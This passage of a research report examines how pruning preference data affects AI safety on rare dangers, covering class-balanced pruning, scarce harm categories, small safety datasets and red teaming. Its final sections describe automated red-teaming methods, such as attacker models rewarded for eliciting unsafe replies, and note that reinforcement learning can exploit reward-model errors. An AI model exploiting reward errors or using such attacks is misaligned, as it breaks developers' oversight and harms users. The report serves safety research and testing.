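| GraNd with DRoP quotas | 91.6 / 83.8 | 55.9 / 30.1 | 48.6 / 10.7 |
| Forgetting | 91.5 / 84.2 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 48.1 / 9.5 |
| Forgetting with DRoP quotas | 91.4 / 84.6 | 64.8 / 34.0 | 42.8 / 12.7 |

The three rows with DRoP quotas have the same class proportions, so comparing them tests the argument for random removal. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was 45.3% when images were chosen at random, 34.0% with Forgetting and 30.1% with GraNd. Random choice also gave worst-class accuracy 9.5 percentage points higher than training on the full dataset, although average accuracy was 6.3 points lower. When Vysogorets and colleagues instead kept all the data and gave more weight to errors on weak classes, worst-class accuracy rose by only 5.7 points.

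### Evidence that light pruning can help

Pruning can improve accuracy on weak classes. Vysogorets and colleagues cite 2023 work by Pote and colleagues, which found that models trained on the 80–90% of the data kept by EL2N were more accurate on weak classes than models trained on all of it. Vysogorets and colleagues' own results are mixed. When GraNd kept 80% of CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8% to 39.0%, but on TinyImageNet it fell from 17.8% to 15.8%.

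Most of these methods remove more images from easy classes than from hard ones, which may explain the gains. The gains disappear when the methods remove much more of the data. With 30% of CIFAR-100 left, GraNd's worst-class accuracy was 12.3%.

Small differences in worst-class accuracy are unreliable. DRoP used half of each test set to calculate quotas, which left about 50 test images per class for CIFAR-100. One changed prediction therefore moves a class's accuracy by two points, and worst-class accuracy is the lowest of 100 such noisy numbers. Averaging over three training runs reduces the noise, but a gain of three points could still be partly luck, while a gain of 9.5 points is harder to attribute to luck.

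### RCAP and later tests

DRoP chooses one subset before the final training run. Hassan, Khare and Paik (2025), in *RCAP*, choose a new subset before every pass through the data. If class $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the dataset and had a total loss of $E_j$ on its selected images in the previous pass, its number of places is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p_j E_j}$$

RCAP gives a class twice as many places as another of the same size if its total loss is four times as high. Within each class, it favours images with high losses, but it caps those losses so that mislabelled images, which a model may get wrong in every pass, don't crowd out the rest.

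Hassan and colleagues compared RCAP with seven other methods on six datasets, including ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose largest class has 196,613 images and smallest has 381. The table gives results, in per cent, for methods that used 10% of the data at a time. TDDS scores images by how they affect training, CCS is designed to cover the whole range of difficulty, and RS2 draws a new random subset for each pass.

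| Method | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, worst class | iNaturalist, average | iNaturalist, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 84.5 | 20.7 | 83.6 | 69.7 |
| TDDS | 69.1 | 0 | 63.2 | 0 |
| CCS | 62.2 | 0 | 79.7 | 56.6 |
| DRoP | 70.2 | 0 | 78.3 | 65.1 |
| RS2 | 83.5 | 23.3 | 70.3 | 0.7 |
| RCAP | 83.5 | 26.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 |

Random selection worked well on ImageNet, where the classes are about the same size, but on iNaturalist it reduced accuracy on the worst class to almost zero. It left each class's share roughly unchanged, but the model trained on only about 38 images from the smallest class in each pass. DRoP therefore needs to set the class quotas first for random removal to work.

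DRoP did worse in these tests than in its own paper. On half of CIFAR-100, its worst-class accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 55.0% for the full dataset, so the large gain disappeared. On ImageNet, its worst-class accuracy was 0% at every pruning rate. One possible reason is that its formula keeps no examples from a class that the preliminary model gets entirely right. With 1,000 classes and few held-out images for each, the model is likely to get some classes entirely right.

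RCAP's advantage may not carry over to a filter that permanently deletes preference pairs before training, because an image that RCAP leaves out of one pass can return in the next. TDDS, CCS and DRoP fix their subsets in advance, so they are closer to such a filter.

*REDUCR*, by Bankes, Hughes and colleagues, also selects data during training and gives priority to classes that need it. On imbalanced web data, this raised worst-class accuracy by around 14% over earlier methods. They tested it on both text and images.

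The most relevant recent test of diversity selection uses three-dimensional shapes. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cut ShapeNet55, whose largest class is 153 times the size of its smallest, from 41,952 objects to 1,100. It reported overall accuracy and the average of the 55 class accuracies, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Selecting objects with high loss gave 60.1% overall but a class average of 25.3%, because it chose mostly objects from common classes. K-centre selection, a diversity method, gave 81.0% overall and a class average of 72.7%.

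K-centre selection was less reliable on ScanObjectNN, a collection of real scans. With 300 objects, its class average was 39.1%, compared with 51.4% for selection by loss. Real scans may contain more of the odd examples that k-centre selection picks early.

A modest quota also helped on ShapeNet55. Zhao and colleagues used another rule for covering the embedding space, but reserved 40% of the places and spread them across the classes. This raised the class average from 73.3% to 77.9% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. DRoP's class average was 60.7%, lower than that of simpler balanced sampling. In all these comparisons, the models also learned from a teacher model trained on the full dataset, which probably reduced the damage from pruning.

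### Groups hidden inside a class

Class quotas can't protect a group that has no label of its own. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background but fail on waterbirds photographed on land. The label "waterbird" covers both groups, much as "medication question" covers both a question about a headache and a disguised question about an overdose.

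Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied such groups in eight image datasets and two text datasets. One of the text datasets, CivilComments, contains online comments for training toxicity classifiers. Accuracy on the worst group was 77.4% when they kept a random 40% of the comments, 63.0% when they kept those with the highest EL2N scores, and 77.8% when they kept those farthest from their cluster centres in embedding space.

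On the more realistic datasets, an example's distance from a centre barely predicted whether it belonged to a minority group. Selection by embeddings was therefore less likely to remove such a group systematically, but it didn't reliably protect one.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also used the hidden labels to select equal numbers of examples from each group. In small subsets, choosing the hardest examples from each group did as badly as choosing at random, or worse. This agrees with DRoP's finding that which examples are chosen within a group matters, as well as how many.

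### Feldman's long-tail argument

A hidden group can be so small that the training data has only one example of it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a single example can matter. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail.

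If a classifier can't work out the label of a rare subpopulation from the rest of the data, it has to memorize the example it has. Feldman defines memorization as the difference that one example makes to the prediction for that example:

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training method, $S$ the dataset, $S \setminus i$ the dataset without example $i$, and $h$ the resulting classifier. If classifiers trained with an example label it correctly 95% of the time, and those trained without it only 20% of the time, the value is 0.75. The second term is the probability that a classifier labels the example correctly after a filter has deleted it. Feldman assumes that predictions for one member of a subpopulation affect predictions for the others, so the deletion can reduce accuracy on all of them.

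The only example of its kind in a dataset of $n$ examples may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about $1/n$, in which case memorizing it noticeably reduces the error rate. It may also come from a subpopulation so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the best strategy is to memorize it either way. If a dataset of 100,000 conversations reflects real use, a frequency of $1/n$ would mean 1,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million a day.

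Together, these rare subpopulations can have a large effect on the overall error rate. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. A method that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about seven percentage points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15% with ten classes.

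The argument is a strong reason not to delete every isolated example as noise. It applies even when an example's label may be wrong, as long as that label is still the most likely one. But if a subpopulation has many other examples, a model can learn the right label from those, and memorizing a wrong one can do harm.

It is less certain how much this matters in practice, because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out, it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. Feldman's result depends on how little a model can infer about one subpopulation from the others, and a large language model can probably infer a lot. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, deleting one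 could affect other subpopulations too.

### What carries over to preference data

The gap between average and worst-class accuracy isn't specific to images. The two-class model also suggests that deleting the most typical headache questions may barely change a model's behaviour on the headache questions that most resemble an overdose question. No experiment has tested this on preference pairs.

DRoP needs a label for every example and an error rate for every class. Preference datasets may have broad harm categories, but a disguised overdose question is likely to be labelled as an ordinary medical question. Results on hidden groups are therefore a better guide to such cases than results on labelled classes.

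An image in these datasets has one correct label, while people can reasonably disagree about which of two poems is better. A model may have a high error rate on poetry pairs because people's tastes differ, and extra pairs won't remove that disagreement. DRoP would still treat poetry as a hard class and keep more of its pairs.

The DRoP experiments mostly trained networks from scratch, and a classifier can't learn to predict a class it has never seen. A language model already has broad knowledge when preference training begins, but that doesn't guarantee that it will handle rare cases well. In Hassan and colleagues' tests, the classifiers that scored 0% on ImageNet's worst class used features from a pretrained vision model, although the layers that chose the class were trained from scratch.

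Worst-class accuracy also ignores severity. Confusing two bird species counts as much as missing an emergency, and the worst class may be one in which mistakes are harmless. If a model gave the wrong reply to 2% of explicit crisis messages and chose the less popular poem 30% of the time, the retention rate under DRoP's formula would be 15 times as high for poetry pairs as for crisis pairs.

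## How scarce examples affect a model's behaviour

A filter that leaves few examples of a danger does little damage if the model can work out the right response from examples of other dangers. Some results suggest it can't, because models do worse on kinds of harm that their training data seldom covers. Other results suggest a few hundred well-chosen examples can make a model refuse harmful requests of almost every kind. Both may be true, because refusing an obvious request for malware is much easier to learn than noticing that a question about painkillers comes from someone in danger.

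### Harm rates by category

The most detailed results come from Kumar and colleagues. They trained three models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on about 7,400 of PiKacHHU's preference pairs. The versions they used had no safety guardrails, so the models had to learn safe behaviour from these pairs. They then tested the models on harmful requests from three benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into harm categories and judged the answers. The table gives percentages pooled over the three models.

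| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers after standard DPO | Harmful answers after staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
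| Fraud, deception | 2.5 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All categories below 5% | 14.0 | 29.7 | 7.5 |
| All categories above 5% | 86.3 | 16.5 | 4.4 |

After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in the scarce categories and 16.5% in the others. Training in stages from easy pairs to hard ones cut these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues point out that the scarce categories improved more, by 22.2 percentage points compared with 12.1 in the others. But both rates fell by about three quarters, and the rate in the scarce categories was still 1.7 times the rate in the others.

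### Other explanations for the gap

Individual categories don't follow the pattern neatly. Illegal activity made up more than a quarter of the training prompts, yet 21.6% of the answers in that category were harmful. Child sexual abuse had only about 70 training pairs, and the models never gave a harmful answer in that category. The "other" category had the highest rate of harmful answers despite making up a tenth of the data. Without it, the rate for the well-represented categories would be 13.8%, and the gap would be wider.

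Some categories are probably harder than others, however much data they have. A request for a campaign speech or for advice on a contract can look harmless, and people disagree about when answering it does harm. Before DPO, the models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the prompts in each benchmark, but the paper doesn't break those rates down by category, so the table can't show how much training changed the rate in each category.

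Cleaning the dataset may also have made some categories both scarce and hard. The judge's rules for unsafe answers covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. They didn't name political campaigning or unqualified advice, so the judge may have found few pairs on those subjects with one safe and one unsafe answer. A model trained on the result would then have few examples of these subjects and no clear rule for them. A simple classifier could tell the test prompts from the training prompts almost perfectly, so the two sets also differ in ways unrelated to category.

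An experiment that deleted pairs from only one category would be a much better test of cause. Kumar and colleagues ran the next best test by repeating staged training on random subsets of all the pairs. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers across the three benchmarks.

| Pairs used | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (about 8,700) | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 12.3 | 46.0 |

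Halving the data made almost no difference to Llama but made Qwen much worse. Each result comes from a single training run, and a smaller dataset probably also meant fewer training steps, so the exact figures are unreliable. On the larger BeaverTails dataset, Qwen did about as well with half of the roughly 36,000 pairs (24.4%) as with all of them (23.2%). The number of pairs a filter can safely remove evidently depends on the model and the size of the original dataset.

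The effect of scarce examples also depends on what the model has already learned. When Kumar and colleagues applied standard DPO to the ordinary versions of the three models, with their guardrails in place, harmful response rates were below 1% on two benchmarks and between 5% and 7% on the third. A developer who adds preference data to such a model may therefore see little damage from a scarce category, at least when the requests are openly harmful. However, the developer who first trained the model may have used thousands of examples of each danger to build those guardrails.

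### Safety from a few hundred examples

The case for small datasets predates these experiments. *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment", 2023) reported good results from fine-tuning a language model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) found that mixing a small number of safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data helps preserve a model's safety, but that too many make it refuse harmless requests. Its safety dataset has 2,483 examples, which pair red-teaming prompts with safe answers written by a language model.

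Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used that dataset to test whether safety examples should cover every harm category. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, chosen either at random or in equal numbers from each category. In a third version, they drew equally from each category but used only refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the average harm score of the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

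| Safety examples | Random | Equal by category | Refusals only, equal by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The number of examples mattered far more than how evenly they covered the categories. Even coverage helped a little with 150 examples but not with 500, much as the benefit of diversity in DOG-DPO nearly vanished in the larger subset. Choosing the most typical examples of each category worked less well. With 1,000 examples, attacks on the model succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for random choice and 6.4% for equal sampling.

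This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse many kinds of request from a few hundred examples, but weaker evidence about rare dangers. The paper reports only averages over test prompts from 14 harm categories, and a random sample of 500 from a pool of 2,483 probably contains at least one example from every large category.

### Repairing a refusal that fails

In a more extreme case, training on 700 examples worked nearly as well as training on about 40,000. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, then dropped sharply just before the answer.

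Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, looks for training examples with the largest drop:

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

Here $I$ is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for two models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Training data | Llama, JailbreakBench | Qwen, JailbreakBench | Llama, WildJailbreak | Qwen, WildJailbreak |
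|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full set, about 40,000 examples | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| About 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 chosen by Cliff-as-a-Judge | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the small set removed most of the problem, but attacks still succeeded two to six times as often as they did after training on the full set. Yin and colleagues didn't report results for 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the selection method.

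The models' refusal scores were also high during the reasoning, which suggests that they had already detected the danger and needed training only to act on it. Yin and colleagues reduced attack success to below 10% without any training examples by switching off a few of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text.

Cliff-as-a-Judge is likely to miss a disguised overdose question, because the model may never detect the danger. The method finds cases in which the model detects harm but fails to act on it, so its refusal score drops. If an openly harmful request has a refusal score of 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end, its drop is 0.7. If the overdose question starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.05, its drop is only 0.05, and the method would leave it out.

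### Choosing which safety examples to add

The choice of examples can matter a great deal when there are fewer than a hundred. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, can weaken its safeguards. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on seven of these tasks and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples in total.

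DataRx measures how much a safety example would add to what the model already does. It starts with 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, and averages the model's internal representations of each set to get two centres, $C_r$ and $C_c$. An example $d$, made up of a request and an answer, gets a refusal score that depends on which centre its own representation $h(d)$ is closer to:

$$s(d) = \cos(h(d), C_r) - \cos(h(d), C_c)$$

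The method averages this score over all the model's layers to get $R(d)$. It then subtracts the score for the model's own answer from the score for the safe answer in the dataset:

$$\text{gap} = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{model}})$$

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own reply scored −0.10. The gap was 0.24, which placed the example near the top of the ranking. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model already refused, and the gap was −0.02.

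The table shows the average attack success rate (%) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after fine-tuning. The safety examples came from either BeaverTails or another dataset, Aegis.

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 20.24 |
| Random | 59.23 | 7.50 |
| Refusals, balanced by harm category | 27.89 | 6.04 |
| DataRx | 13.70 | 4.31 |

The headline fall from 59.23% to 13.70% overstates what DataRx adds, because the random BeaverTails examples made the model much less safe than adding none. BeaverTails contains many harmful answers, and random selection included them, while DataRx chose only among refusals. Balanced refusals alone account for about two thirds of the fall, to 27.89%. The fairest measure of what DataRx adds is therefore the drop from 27.89% to 13.70%, or from 6.04% to 4.31% with the cleaner Aegis data.

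Even so, the result supports choosing examples that a model currently gets wrong. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on prompts that the model had answered unsafely reduced attack success more than training on prompts it had already refused. If a filter drops the few prompts that a model answers unsafely, adding hundreds that it already refuses may not make up for the loss. DataRx would pass over a crisis conversation, because the right reply to a suicidal person isn't a refusal.

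### Why refusals generalize

Refusing is easy to learn partly because the answer hardly changes from one prompt to the next. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes refusal as a small, nearly constant output that a model learns to give to a wide range of harmful prompts. Answers to harmful requests also resemble one another more than answers to ordinary ones do. Once a model has learned to decline harmful requests, it only has to recognise a new kind of harm to refuse it. The paper also suggests that being so easy to learn makes refusal brittle, because later fine-tuning can easily overwrite it.

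Different kinds of harmful output also depend on some of the same parameters in a model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual parameters that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They set these parameters, at most about 0.001% of the model, to zero. Zeroing the parameters found using only malware requests also made the model much less able to produce hate speech or instructions for physical harm. Nearly every other combination of categories gave a similar result. In one family of models, these parameters became easier to separate from those used for ordinary tasks as alignment training went on, especially after preference optimization.

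Preference pairs about one danger could therefore plausibly change how a model handles another. But the experiment concerns the ability to write harmful content, which doesn't include the dose on a painkiller packet. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so recognition seems to depend at least partly on other parameters.

Part of a model's representation of harm is also specific to each category. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) removed the component that harm categories share from a model's representation of each one. What remained could still trigger a refusal, though the effect varied in strength among the three models tested. Copyright may be a practical example. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) excluded copyright requests from its safety test because even fully safety-trained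 models handled them badly, probably because the training data had few good examples.

### Dangers that a model has to recognise

Evidence on less obvious harm is mixed. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divided safety prompts by what makes them risky. "Explicit" prompts contain risky content but no malicious intent, such as a question that mentions a banned drug. "Implicit" prompts have malicious intent but no risky words, such as veiled insults or attempts to lure someone into wrongdoing. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with DPO on varying amounts of both types, mixed with about 260,000 general examples.

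Safety on implicit prompts improved quickly, but adding more than about 3,000 implicit examples helped little. Safety on explicit prompts was still improving as explicit examples approached 100,000. Tan and colleagues think the model lacked facts. A model that confuses diacetylmorphine (heroin) with paracetamol can't answer safely however cautious it is, and learning about one banned drug doesn't teach it the name of another. When they let a model look up information and review its own answer, its safety score on explicit prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.90.

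Recognising bad intent thus seems to generalise better than knowledge of particular dangers. But 3,000 examples is far more than a diversity filter might leave for a rare emergency. The disguised overdose question is also harder than these implicit prompts, because its last message contains no risky words or malice.

Dangers that appear only in context are closer to the rare cases this report covers. In *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 455 pictures with innocent questions for which an ordinary answer could cause harm, such as a photograph of a charcoal grill in a closed room with a question about how to keep the room warm. The benchmark also includes an openly malicious version of each question. GPT-5.1 missed the danger in 34.5% of the innocent versions but only 1.5% of the malicious ones. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers deliberately kept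 cases that leading models had failed.

They also trained smaller models with DPO on a general safety dataset of images and text. The failure rate of LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 54.5% to 15.6% on the malicious questions, but only from 92.3% to 78.2% on the innocent ones. DPO therefore removed about 70% of the malicious failures and 15% of the innocent ones. This is the clearest sign that training on open harm transfers poorly to hidden harm.

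A newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, became worse at spotting hidden dangers after DPO. Its failure rate rose by 1.5 percentage points according to the paper's text, but by 11.2 according to one of the paper's tables. But the rate fell from 67.5% to 16.7% when the prompt included a safety policy for the relevant category. The model could often detect the danger, but it didn't check for one unless prompted.

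Examples of hidden danger might teach that habit. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,583 examples, including 1,583 with hidden dangers, and its failure rate fell to 5.7%. They also changed the training method to reward answers the model would be more likely to give with the policy in its prompt. The rate was 28.0% with a simpler reward for good outcomes. The hidden-danger examples came from the same process as the benchmark, so the model may do worse on other kinds of danger.

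### Answers other than refusal

One of the main reasons a few refusal examples have a large effect is that a model can learn a refusal as a fixed sentence. It can't learn a crisis reply this way, because it has to recognise the crisis and then use the details of that conversation. The gap between single messages and longer conversations in Anthropic's tests is consistent with this, but those tests don't show whether more crisis examples would have closed the gap.

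Experiments on small safety datasets provide little evidence about such replies because most of the datasets leave them out. Yin and colleagues treat a clear refusal as the sign of safety. Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers more than safe but helpful replies to the same kind of request did, but a test of harmfulness does not measure how useful a reply is to someone in distress. *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, includes only requests that almost everyone would call harmful. Its developers discarded prompts that looked benign or that people might find hard to judge, which could easily have included the overdose question.

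Developers can train models to give safe answers without relying on refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model on whether its answer is safe, instead of on whether it should refuse the request. Compared with refusal training, this maintained or improved safety in every reported category, including illicit activity and hate, and made the answers more helpful. The reported categories don't include suicide or self-harm. The comparison also changes the training method rather than the number of examples, so it doesn't show how few examples a model needs to learn this kind of answer.

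Kumar and colleagues' categories have the same limitation, since none of them separates suicide from other physical harm. A model could therefore have a low harmful response rate for physical harm and still reply poorly to people in crisis, particularly if a brief refusal counts as safe.

### Reward models with few comparisons

Scarce preference pairs can do further damage when a developer uses them to train a reward model, because reinforcement learning then uses its scores on answers that no person has compared. Suppose people prefer the crisis reply to the dosage reply in 90% of comparisons. The correct difference between the two scores is then $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. If the reward model learned this difference only from $n$ independent comparisons, with $p$ the probability that people prefer the crisis reply, the estimate would have a standard error of roughly

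$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 1,000 comparisons, that is about 0.1. With ten it is about 1.1, half the size of the difference itself.

A real reward model also learns from similar examples, which can make the estimate better or worse. Comparisons from other emergencies may help it recognise this one. But thousands of headache questions train it to give high scores to answers that state a clear dose, and it may do the same in the overdose conversation. That error would be systematic, and more headache comparisons could reinforce it.

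Reinforcement learning can turn a modest scoring error into a large change in behaviour. In the standard form that Tan and colleagues describe, training looks for a model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. If training reaches the best solution, the odds between any two answers $a$ and $b$ become

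$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

For example, a model might initially give the crisis reply 90% of the time and the dosage reply 10% of the time. If the reward model wrongly scores the dosage reply one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.25, the odds of the dosage reply grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. The model would end up giving the dosage reply about 86% of the time.

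Random errors can have a similar effect, because reinforcement learning tries many answers and favours those that the reward model scores too highly. If 16 equally good answers have independent scoring errors, the top-scoring answer is overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. These errors have a larger standard deviation where comparisons are scarce, so the model can get more reward from answers that score well only because of errors.

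How much this matters depends on which prompts the developer uses for reinforcement learning. If they come from the same filtered dataset, the model rarely trains on crisis conversations, and its behaviour there changes mostly as a side effect of training on other prompts. If the developer adds many crisis prompts without adding crisis comparisons to the reward model's training data, the model gets far more practice at exploiting the reward model's errors. DPO avoids this problem because it trains only on answers that people or a judge have compared. But without crisis pairs, it doesn't directly train the model to prefer the crisis reply.

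## Red teaming and testing for rare failures

A developer with too few preference pairs about a danger can get more through red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Red teaming can also test the finished model. But developers reward variety and merge similar results in red teaming too, so it can thin out the same cases that a diversity filter removes.

### From failed conversations to preference pairs

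*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the process at Anthropic. Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to make AI assistants say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. In the resulting preference pair, the prompt is the conversation so far, the rejected answer is the reply the worker picked, and the chosen answer is the other reply. Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons. As in PKU-SafeRLHF, both replies can be harmful, so a specialist may have to write a better one before the developer uses the pair.

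The crowdworkers covered some dangers much more thoroughly than others. When reviewers labelled the topics of 1,000 attempts, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common, while self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the less common. The instructions encouraged workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk, which protects workers but may also have steered them away from the most distressing subjects. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge other gaps, including that nobody tried to get harmful code from the models, although the models had learned from code.

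The collection was also repetitive. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attempts, and some reused a template, changing only a word or two, because they earned more by finishing more tasks.

### Rewards for new kinds of failure

Repetition of this kind gives developers a good reason to ask for variety. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reproduces instructions to "collect diverse examples" of harmful stereotypes, given to testers in an exercise at KAIST, a South Korean university.

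Automated systems need a numerical version of that request. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained one model to write prompts that make another model respond unsafely. The attacking model makes a series of attempts, and each attempt $p_T$ after the first earns a novelty reward:

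$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T} \cos(e_{p_t}, e_{p_T})$$

Here $e_p$ is the embedding of a prompt, so the reward depends on how far the new attempt is from the most similar earlier one. The system multiplies this distance by a success score. If we ignore the other terms, a fully successful attempt with a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one earns 0.1, while an attempt with a success score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.3. The attacking model therefore learns to stop exploiting a weakness soon after finding it, even if the weakness is severe and has many variants.

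Beutel and colleagues also tested a version that removes the part of each embedding that reflects the attacker's goal, so the reward depends mainly on style. The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts.

| Attacking model | Success rate (%) | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
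| Reward for success only | 96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier novelty reward | 69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Novelty within a series | 86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Novelty of style within a series | 79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Without a novelty reward, the model repeated nearly the same successful prompt. With the newer rewards, its prompts were much more varied but somewhat less successful, although results differed widely between runs.

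These scores don't guarantee that the attacks cover more dangers. Prompts from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to people, despite seemingly high diversity scores. The attacking model could also raise its novelty by adding arbitrary text, so Beutel and colleagues penalized long prompts. They also gave each attempt a specific goal, but models trained on a series of attempts achieved it only 3% of the time. These models mostly pursued anything a general moderation system would flag. An attacking model assigned to a rare danger could therefore drift towards an easier one.

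According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), existing novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage diversity at first, but the effect fades as optimization continues.

### What merging loses

Some systems limit the number of similar findings they keep. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid with ten risk categories and ten styles of prompt. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, which is replaced only if a judge decides that a new prompt draws a more unsafe response. Even after 2,000 rounds of search, the grid can hold at most ten prompts about self-harm, one per style.

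The method also discards any new prompt worded too much like the one it came from, which removed about 24% of candidates. Without that rule, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts were much more repetitive. A later system, *RainbowPlus* (2025), stores several prompts in each cell. Against one model, it produced 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for the older method.

Merging similar failures into one finding hides how often the failure occurs and which versions of it survive a fix. Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations and record 60 failures, all variants of the disguised overdose question. If the developer merges them and keeps a single conversation as the example, the failure appears to have happened once, although the model failed in 2% of the conversations.

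The developer then retrains the model, but nine of the 60 variants still get a dangerous reply. Retesting with one random variant would miss the remaining failures 85% of the time. Retesting with ten would miss them about 17% of the time, and retesting with all 60 would find all nine.

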